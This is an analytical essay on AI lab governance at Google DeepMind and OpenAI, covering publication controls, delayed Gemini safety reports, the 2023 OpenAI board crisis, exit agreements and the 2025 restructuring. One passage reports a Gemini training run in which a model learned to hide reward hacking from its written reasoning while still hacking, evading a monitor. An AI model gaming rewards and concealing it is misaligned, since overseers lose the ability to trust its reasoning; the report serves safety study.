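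DeepMind's senior managers later negotiated to put their sensitive research under an independent legal structure, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that they proposed, among other options, a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. The founders thought that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In *Supremacy* (2024), the journalist Parmy Olson writes that Google at first suggested that it might make DeepMind a separate company under Alphabet. The two sides later discussed a "global interest company" with a public purpose and continuing ties to Google.

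DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman also looked for money elsewhere. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, says they persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards leaving Google, and that lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let them go (Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026)). The pledge would not have covered DeepMind's costs for long, since its accounts show that they exceeded £700 million in 2019 and that nearly all its income came from other Alphabet companies.

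Google called off the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Google had a commercial reason to refuse, since agreeing would have meant giving up control of a lab it had paid for and whose work it used in its products. No public account links the refusal to a particular safety finding.

DeepMind has since moved closer to the product business. Google merged it with another of its AI groups, Google Brain, in April 2023. In August 2026 Hassabis became chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the lab, reporting to Google's chief executive (Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to benefit humanity had not changed and that his primary focus was delivering Gemini, Google's family of AI models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis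 Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The lab has a council on extreme risks, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg (Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page), but it is an internal body without the separate legal structure that the founders had wanted.

### The paper by Timnit Gebru and her colleagues

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team of 12 at Google that studied the ethics of AI. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critical survey of research on large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT. They argued that training these models used a lot of energy, and that the training text included too much of the web for anyone to check it for prejudice. They also warned that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. The models they discussed included BERT, which Google already used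 in its search engine.

A Google reviewer approved the paper in October. In November a vice-president told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that without answers she would arrange a date to leave. Google ended her employment at once, also citing an email in which she had told colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were pointless. Gebru says Google fired her for questioning the order, while Google says it accepted her resignation and brought the date forward.

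Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said Gebru and her co-authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of two weeks. He also said the paper dwelt on harms and left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that reviewers often approved papers at short notice. The paper passed peer review, and a conference published it in March 2021. By then Google had also fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

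It is fair to call a survey one-sided if it omits attempts to fix the problems it lists, but the usual remedy is to ask for the missing references. Google instead asked the authors to withdraw the paper. Dean complained about how it portrayed the technology, which suggests a reputational motive. The paper contained no secret methods that a rival could copy, and neither side's account mentions a fear of lawsuits. The quarrel over Gebru's email makes it harder to say how much the paper alone contributed to her departure.

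### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin reported that Google had added a new stage to its review of research. Reviewers had long checked papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Under the new policy, which three employees said began in June 2020, scientists were to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, such as analysing faces or emotions and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also included dozens of other topics, such as bias in Google's own services, self-driving cars, COVID-19, China and systems that recommend content.

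Google explained on an internal web page that seemingly harmless projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". The explanation did not mention competitors. The policy also let lawyers discourage a study before it began, although Reuters did not report that they had.

Reuters found three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. For one, on recommendation systems of the kind YouTube uses, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. Their draft had warned that such systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version said that the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google's products. In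 another paper, on understanding foreign languages, the authors toned down a reference to Google Translate's mistakes at reviewers' request.

Lawyers' concerns are easier to see in a third paper, which showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. The researchers had explained in a draft that such output could infringe copyright or break European privacy law, but they deleted the explanation after the review. Google let them publish the experiment, so outsiders could still draw the legal conclusion. But a US court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, and a written warning from a company's own scientists would help a plaintiff argue that the company knew its technology might infringe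 copyright.

Four staff researchers, including Mitchell, told Reuters that Google was starting to interfere with important studies of harm. Google declined to comment on the story. Dean had said that Google's researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three altered papers do not show how often reviewers changed a result in a body of work that large, because Reuters could report only the cases that employees brought to it.

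In December 2023, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones found what he considered a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that was already on sale and used by Microsoft. He reported it to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. When he got no answer, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the generator. Jones said that Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the letter and promised him a reason but never gave one. He deleted it. He later wrote to members of Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, reporting that Microsoft's image tool produced violent and sexual pictures from innocent requests. OpenAI said that his technique did not bypass its safeguards, and Microsoft said that employees should use its internal reporting channels. The lawyers' involvement suggests a concern about legal exposure, but they may also have been enforcing confidentiality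 or protecting Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

### DeepMind's publication rules in 2025

In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, investors worried that Google had lost its lead. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder, citing seven current and former scientists (The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One current researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today.

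The six-month embargo is the clearest example of a competitive motive in Google's record, because it gives the company's own engineers a head start. Researchers also said that DeepMind held back work showing its models performing poorly (Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). Withholding it would protect both sales and reputation. But they said DeepMind had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too. One scientist told the *Financial Times* that managers feared such a paper would look like retaliation.

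DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it gave affected developers time to fix the flaws before publication. The scientists were anonymous and the news reports did not identify the withheld papers, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. A poor score against a competitor is a safety finding only if the weakness can hurt somebody. The reports are good evidence that DeepMind became more secretive, but not that it hid a danger to users.

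### Safety reports for Gemini

Google has also promised to publish safety tests when it releases a model. In July 2023, it and other AI companies pledged to the White House that they would report on the capabilities, limits and safety of significant new models. Google made related promises at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent breach of those promises. Google answered that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow. It published a six-page document on 16 April, which an AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome", according to a headline on Fortune's *DeepMind Technologies* page. A longer technical report followed at the end of April.

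In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of a "breach of trust" over the delay (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google said it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. Calling the release experimental let Google offer the model to the public and postpone the report while it was competing with OpenAI for users. Google most likely delayed the report because it was rushing to compete. Legal exposure was probably not the main worry, since publishing a few weeks late would have done little to reduce it.

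The delay still mattered because people outside Google could not weigh one of the model's safety results when it first became available. The company later reported that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the level its safety policy treats as dangerous.

Google was more forthcoming about a later model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon". Thirteen days later Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs to more than 90 pages. The report covers the risks of help with weapons and cyberattacks, manipulation of users and loss of human control, and includes tests by outsiders. California law may explain some of the improvement. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a report on a powerful new model by the time they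 release it.

The report also disclosed a mistake. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that in one training run Google accidentally penalised the model for shortcuts that appeared in this reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning while still taking it.

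Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. At the start, the reasoning omitted 11.2% of the model's hacks. By the end it omitted 36.4%, which a monitor reading the reasoning would have missed. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the share of hacks mentioned was about the same at the end as at the start, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the increase in omissions.

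California's law did not obviously require Google to reveal this, because the run was small and "not part of any production model". The disclosure helps other developers, who could otherwise make the same mistake and take the clean-looking reasoning as a sign of success. It also shows that a corporation with no public-benefit charter or independent board can publish an embarrassing result.

But Google had little to lose by publishing this result. No customer had used the model from that run, so nobody could claim that it had injured them. Rivals learned little of commercial value, and OpenAI researchers had already shown in March 2025 that penalising a model's stated intentions could teach it to hide them. The result also supported Google's existing policy of not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Publishing a finding that Gemini had worsened its users' delusions would have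 harmed Google much more.

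## OpenAI's capped-profit structure and the board crisis of 2023

DeepMind's founders asked for a legal structure that would keep any single company from controlling their technology, and Google refused. By then OpenAI had built such a structure for itself. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

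Donations could not pay for that work for long. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. OpenAI needed investors, and in March 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit to attract them.

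### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI (2019) called the new entity, OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit's board controlled it. Investors and employees became limited partners, with a claim on the profits but no control. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

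All OpenAI investors and employees signed papers that put the mission first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". This warning appeared in a large purple box at the start. Under the operating agreement that Frazier quotes, the company's duty to the mission takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI also told investors that it might never make a profit and could spend all its cash on research. These terms were stricter than the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance profit and mission.

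OpenAI capped each investor's return at a multiple of the sum invested. First-round investors could collect up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. A $10 million investment could therefore return at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. If that investment's share of the profits reached $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the remaining $500 million.

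The cap changed investors' incentives only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. Suppose a $10 million stake, with returns capped at $1 billion, is on course to return $200 million, and OpenAI delays a product to fix a safety problem, which cuts the return to $150 million. The investor loses the whole $50 million, just as in an ordinary company. If the stake were on course for $2 billion and the delay cut that to $1.5 billion, the investor would still collect $1 billion, and the nonprofit, whose board has to decide how cautious to be, would lose the $500 million.

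OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor separately. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and was not part of the round with the 100-fold cap (Fortune, 2019). Its terms became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers put Microsoft's caps at 20 times its first $1 billion, six times another $2 billion in 2021, and six times $10 billion in 2023. The last cap started at $60 billion and rose by 20% a year, so it would have reached about $370 billion after ten increases. Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would get 2% of the profits until outside investors had collected $261 billion in returns. Microsoft's finance chief had written in an internal email that the original cap was neither "terribly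 constraining nor terribly altruistic".

Investors also had a strong incentive to push for revenue until they reached their caps. According to the same filing, Microsoft's board approved $2 billion for the first investment, but the company halved it, hoping a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". Microsoft later told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion. Musk's lawyers selected this material to win a case, so it probably shows Microsoft's most commercial behavior.

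The structure did not specify what OpenAI had to disclose. Directors who put the mission above profit still had to judge whether publishing a particular safety finding would serve the mission. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. The 2019 announcement did not describe how safety findings would reach the board. In practice, the directors relied on what the chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues told them.

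### Helen Toner's paper

Helen Toner joined the board in 2021. She also worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which in October 2023 published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. They argued that governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable through "costly signals", meaning statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it goes back on its word. A company might commit publicly to testing its models, for example, or pay for testing facilities in advance.

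One of the paper's three case studies covered the release of language models. Toner and her co-authors noted that OpenAI had published a document on the risks of GPT-4, which researchers received well. But they argued that the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the document, because the launch seemed to push rivals into "frantic corner-cutting". Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product. Toner and her co-authors treated this delay as a costly signal of restraint, since Anthropic gave up an early lead. The comparison was open to dispute, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is showing restraint or its product isn't ready.

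Altman objected to the paper on other grounds. In an email seen by the *New York Times* and described by Futurism, he said that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating a leak of users' data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. The commission was also looking into whether OpenAI had broken consumer-protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information through ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2023).

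Altman's concern about legal exposure was reasonable. A regulator would rather quote a company's director than an outside critic, and courts can treat what a company's agents say about matters within their role as evidence against it. However, Toner wrote the paper as a Georgetown researcher, drew on public information and did not reveal any safety finding from inside OpenAI. Altman was asking a director to weigh the company's legal risk before criticising it, although her board's job was to put the mission ahead of the company's interests.

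Other people at OpenAI also disliked the paper. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, later testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" and that he had at one point supported asking Toner to leave. According to Fortune (2024), Toner says Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board. One of them, Tasha McCauley, testified that Altman had misrepresented her view by claiming she thought Toner should obviously go.

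The board had only six members by then, because three directors had left earlier in 2023 and the rest could not agree on replacements. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a majority and let him fill the empty seats. Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would have outnumbered McCauley and Adam D'Angelo by three to two. That count assumes Sutskever would have voted with Altman, but Sutskever was already preparing the case against him.

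### The dismissal and the return

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

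OpenAI's executives soon told the directors that the company would collapse unless Altman returned, and that this would defeat the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. The purple box had warned investors of something like this, but nothing in it required employees to stay. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's complaint that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her. By her account, he argued that the directors would breach their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart, and she answered that the nonprofit's mission came first.

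On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outside technology executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group and offered jobs to their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it, and later testified that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed".

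OpenAI's employees had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. According to Heath, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated in a text exchange with Altman and Microsoft's chief executive that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares. OpenAI says there is "zero support" for the claim that employees backed Altman for financial reasons. The employees' letter does not settle the question, because both loyal employees and those worried about their shares would have signed it.

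Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

### What came out in *Musk v. Altman*

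The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to the summary, the former directors had lost trust in Altman but had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, and his conduct did not require his removal. Most of the details became public through Musk's lawsuit, in which discovery produced thousands of pages of documents and sworn testimony. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and owned a competitor, xAI, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back.

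Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He put the evidence in a 52-page memo and sent it to the three outside directors in a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Many of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that she was discussing Altman's return with him while privately supporting the board's decision to remove him.

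McCauley's deposition gives the most specific account of the board's reasons. She agreed with a lawyer's list of six incidents, three of which concerned a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review new models. Altman had claimed that the safety board had approved three improvements to GPT-4. He had also failed to tell the directors about a test release of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review. In the third incident, he had said that the legal department did not think GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, needed a review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also describes the release in India as a red flag for the directors.

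In a fourth incident, Altman had delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board. The directors had considered four safety researchers, and Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with a startup background instead. In the remaining two incidents, he falsely reported McCauley's opinion of Toner and did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release. Toner said directors learned of the launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal.

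Toner also testified that Altman had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies, while he served as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The rule barring directors with a stake from voting on conflicts could work only if directors reported their interests.

Altman denied deceiving anyone. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he spoke of "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust". According to the Daily Journal, he also doubted that candour was the full reason for his dismissal, pointing out that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning". Sutskever conceded weaknesses in his evidence and said he had learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He had not asked the company lawyer named in his memo about GPT-4 Turbo, and he did not know whether the safety board had reviewed the model.

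On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). OpenAI had argued that the deadline was three years for a breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal (Free Press Journal), but the judge told his lawyer that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026). No court has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity by building a profitable business under it.

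### Why the board lost

Taylor and Summers argued that the dispute was about candour rather than safety. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* describes an article in which they wrote that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing Altman. The directors' own statement in November 2023 did not mention safety, and none of the six incidents involved a test result showing that a model was dangerous.

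Four of them concerned the checks meant to catch such results. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so that it was "basically impossible" to know how well they worked (ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*). Candour seems to have been the main issue, but it mattered so much partly because directors without laboratory staff of their own needed honest reports from the chief executive to supervise safety and protect the mission.

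Even if the directors had good reasons to dismiss Altman, they still had to make the decision last. Altman has said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure, according to California Insider. The nonprofit's control gave the directors authority over who ran OpenAI, but they could not stop the engineers from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them. A note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), calls employees paid in equity "superstakeholders" because a company cannot easily do without them and they care more about profit than about the social mission. The profit cap did little to change the interests of OpenAI's employees in 2023, since most of them could still gain a great deal from a rising share price.

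But the board still had some power. Altman came back only after the directors agreed to reinstate him, and they obtained an investigation, a seat for D'Angelo and a delay before Altman rejoined the board. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that directors whom investors cannot remove may do too much as well as too little. In their view, OpenAI's board nearly wiped out the investors, and it also set back its own mission because safety-minded researchers later left to found possible competitors. The harm to the mission is harder to establish than the harm to investors, because a safety researcher who leaves OpenAI may do just as much for humanity elsewhere.

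There is better evidence that the directors handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever, who voted for it, testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The directors relied on screenshots from two executives without checking all the claims. They did not prepare Microsoft or the staff, and they asked 770 people to accept an accusation without giving examples.

The release in India was an obvious example for the directors to cite, but citing it would have meant announcing, during a federal investigation, that a model had reached users without the required safety review. It isn't known whether this worried them. A fuller explanation would probably have won them some support, but perhaps not enough, since employees would still have had Microsoft's offer and faced losing the share sale. The directors could remove Altman but couldn't replace him without the staff's consent,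 and their silence made that consent harder to get.

### The exit agreements of 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led research on controlling future AI systems, left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Few departing employees were so blunt, and the journalist Kelsey Piper soon reported one reason in Vox. OpenAI had been asking people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salaries.

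OpenAI could make this threat because its employees held units in the capped-profit company rather than ordinary shares. They could normally turn these units into cash only in sales that OpenAI organised. Its documents let it cancel a former employee's units or exclude the person from those sales. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

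An agreement of this kind leaves safety findings intact, and a former employee who has signed one must still answer a subpoena. But injured users and regulators have to know that a finding exists before they can ask for it, and they often learn where to look from people like Frances Haugen, who leaked Meta's research. At OpenAI, such people risked losing their equity if they publicly described how the company handled safety.

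Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading the clause, but the company had used it when dealing with departing staff. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from the ban on criticism, unless both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

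In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards the commission pays to whistleblowers. A commission rule forbids companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

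OpenAI's mission-first structure did not prevent it from asking departing employees to sign away their right to criticise it. The company was still doing this in March 2024, when its new board announced a whistleblower hotline, which OpenAI lists among the reforms that followed the 2023 crisis. OpenAI dropped the terms after a journalist published them, and there is no public account of the board objecting before then.

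## The conditions set on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

Within months of dropping its exit agreements, OpenAI set out to replace its capped-profit structure because it wanted more capital than that structure could easily attract. Its investors were entitled to a limited share of future profits, while most investors expect ordinary shares whose value grows with the company. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, said OpenAI's nonprofit form had made it hard to raise money and to pay employees in equity. Some investors also set deadlines. In March 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

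OpenAI published its first plan in December 2024, under which the business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and spend its money on health care, education and science, but it would no longer control the company.

### Why two states could object

A charity has no shareholders to object if its directors give away its assets, so state law gives that role to the attorney general. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated"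 to its purpose, and either attorney general could have asked a court to enforce that pledge. Because SoftBank's deadline was approaching, even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have been expensive.

More than 60 California nonprofits wanted the attorneys general to go further and move OpenAI's charitable assets to an independent organisation. They cited Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that shifted its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

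Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of the restructuring in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to analyse it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and in late October both officials let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI with nearly the same terms.

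Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees and AI safety advocates, had urged the two officials to block the first plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares that plan with the old structure and the outcome:

| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the whole business | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and approves safety and security decisions |
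| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would at best balance the two | Mission only on safety and security, balance elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right |

The restructuring removed the profit caps. A warrant gives the nonprofit extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better. The old caps had a similar drawback, since they also rewarded the nonprofit for enormous profits.

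### Who chooses the directors

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC through a special class of shares. As long as it holds them, it has the "sole power" to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not make that power exclusive. The PBC's certificate of incorporation also allows shareholders to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

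The Foundation's 26% stake makes such a vote difficult. The other shareholders held 74%, so the holders of about 90% of those shares would have had to vote for removal. A funding round in March 2026 may have cut the Foundation's stake to about 22%, which would lower the required share to about 86%. Investors could still remove a director who seemed too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

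The larger weakness is that the Foundation and the PBC have almost the same directors. At first the only exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and sits only on the Foundation's board. The memorandum requires one more Foundation-only director within a year. On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. If the Foundation considered dismissing a PBC director for putting profit above safety, that director and fellow PBC directors would hold most of the votes.

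The attorneys general required these nine directors to take annual training on their separate duties. They also required most PBC directors to be independent, but let the PBC board decide whether a director's outside interests are a problem. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

### The mission-only rule and the SSC

On most questions the PBC's directors balance profit against the public benefit, as Delaware law requires, but on safety and security issues they may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI had to put this rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

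The memorandum doesn't define what counts as a safety or security issue, but it applies the rule to everything SSC members do and decide in that role, and to the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. The rule therefore covers a danger that the committee takes up. It is less clear whether the rule covers a decision that nobody has brought to the committee, or one on a related subject such as lobbying against a safety law.

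The SSC began in May 2024 as an advisory committee with Altman among its members, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, Altman left the committee, Kolter became chair, and the board gave it power to delay releases. Under the memorandum, the SSC belongs to the Foundation, and a contract with the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

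The details are in a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and in the contract. OpenAI has published neither, but it promised to give California a copy of the contract.

### A serious flaw in a profitable model

Suppose OpenAI's researchers discover that its best-selling model sometimes copies customers' passwords into public files. Fixing this would take the model off the market for two months. The company's lawyers advise against publishing the finding, because customers could use it in court.

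Executives would make the first decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model is safe to release, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the final decision. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary of its conditions includes a requirement for researchers or executives to report such a flaw to the SSC. Kolter may attend every PBC board meeting and receives whatever safety information the PBC's directors receive, but he has no automatic right to hear about a flaw that executives don't report to the directors. OpenAI's board had the same problem in 2023, when it depended on Altman for information about safety reviews.

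The Safety and Security Committee could ask for the information it needs. The Foundation can use the public benefit corporation's staff and research without charge, and if the two disagree about what it reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee heard a rumour about passwords, it could borrow engineers to check it, but they would still work for the company whose product they were investigating.

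Once it knew of the flaw, the SSC could order a repair. The memorandum refers to halting a model's "release", and this model is already on sale. But the committee also oversees deployment, so it could probably have the model withdrawn to reduce the risk.

A warning to customers would let them change their passwords, so the committee could reasonably call it a safety measure. A technical paper that helped other developers avoid the same flaw would be harder to classify that way, because it would do less to protect OpenAI's customers. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's summary requires anyone to publish a safety finding.

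The directors could not keep the model on sale to protect the share price. Lost subscriptions and the cost of lawsuits both hurt stockholders, so the rule excludes both as reasons in themselves. But a director could argue that a ruinous lawsuit would leave OpenAI without the money to pursue its mission, or that withdrawing the model would help a less careful rival. OpenAI defended the restructuring by arguing that its mission needed capital. The memorandum does not specify whether directors may count money as a means to the mission, so they could still use much of the excluded reasoning.

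There can also be good reasons for secrecy. If OpenAI announced the flaw before repairing it, thieves would know where to look for passwords.

The lawyers could still describe the legal exposure, but the directors would then have to disregard what it could cost stockholders. An outsider would struggle to check whether they had, because attorney-client privilege would normally protect the advice, and minutes that mentioned only the mission would be weak evidence.

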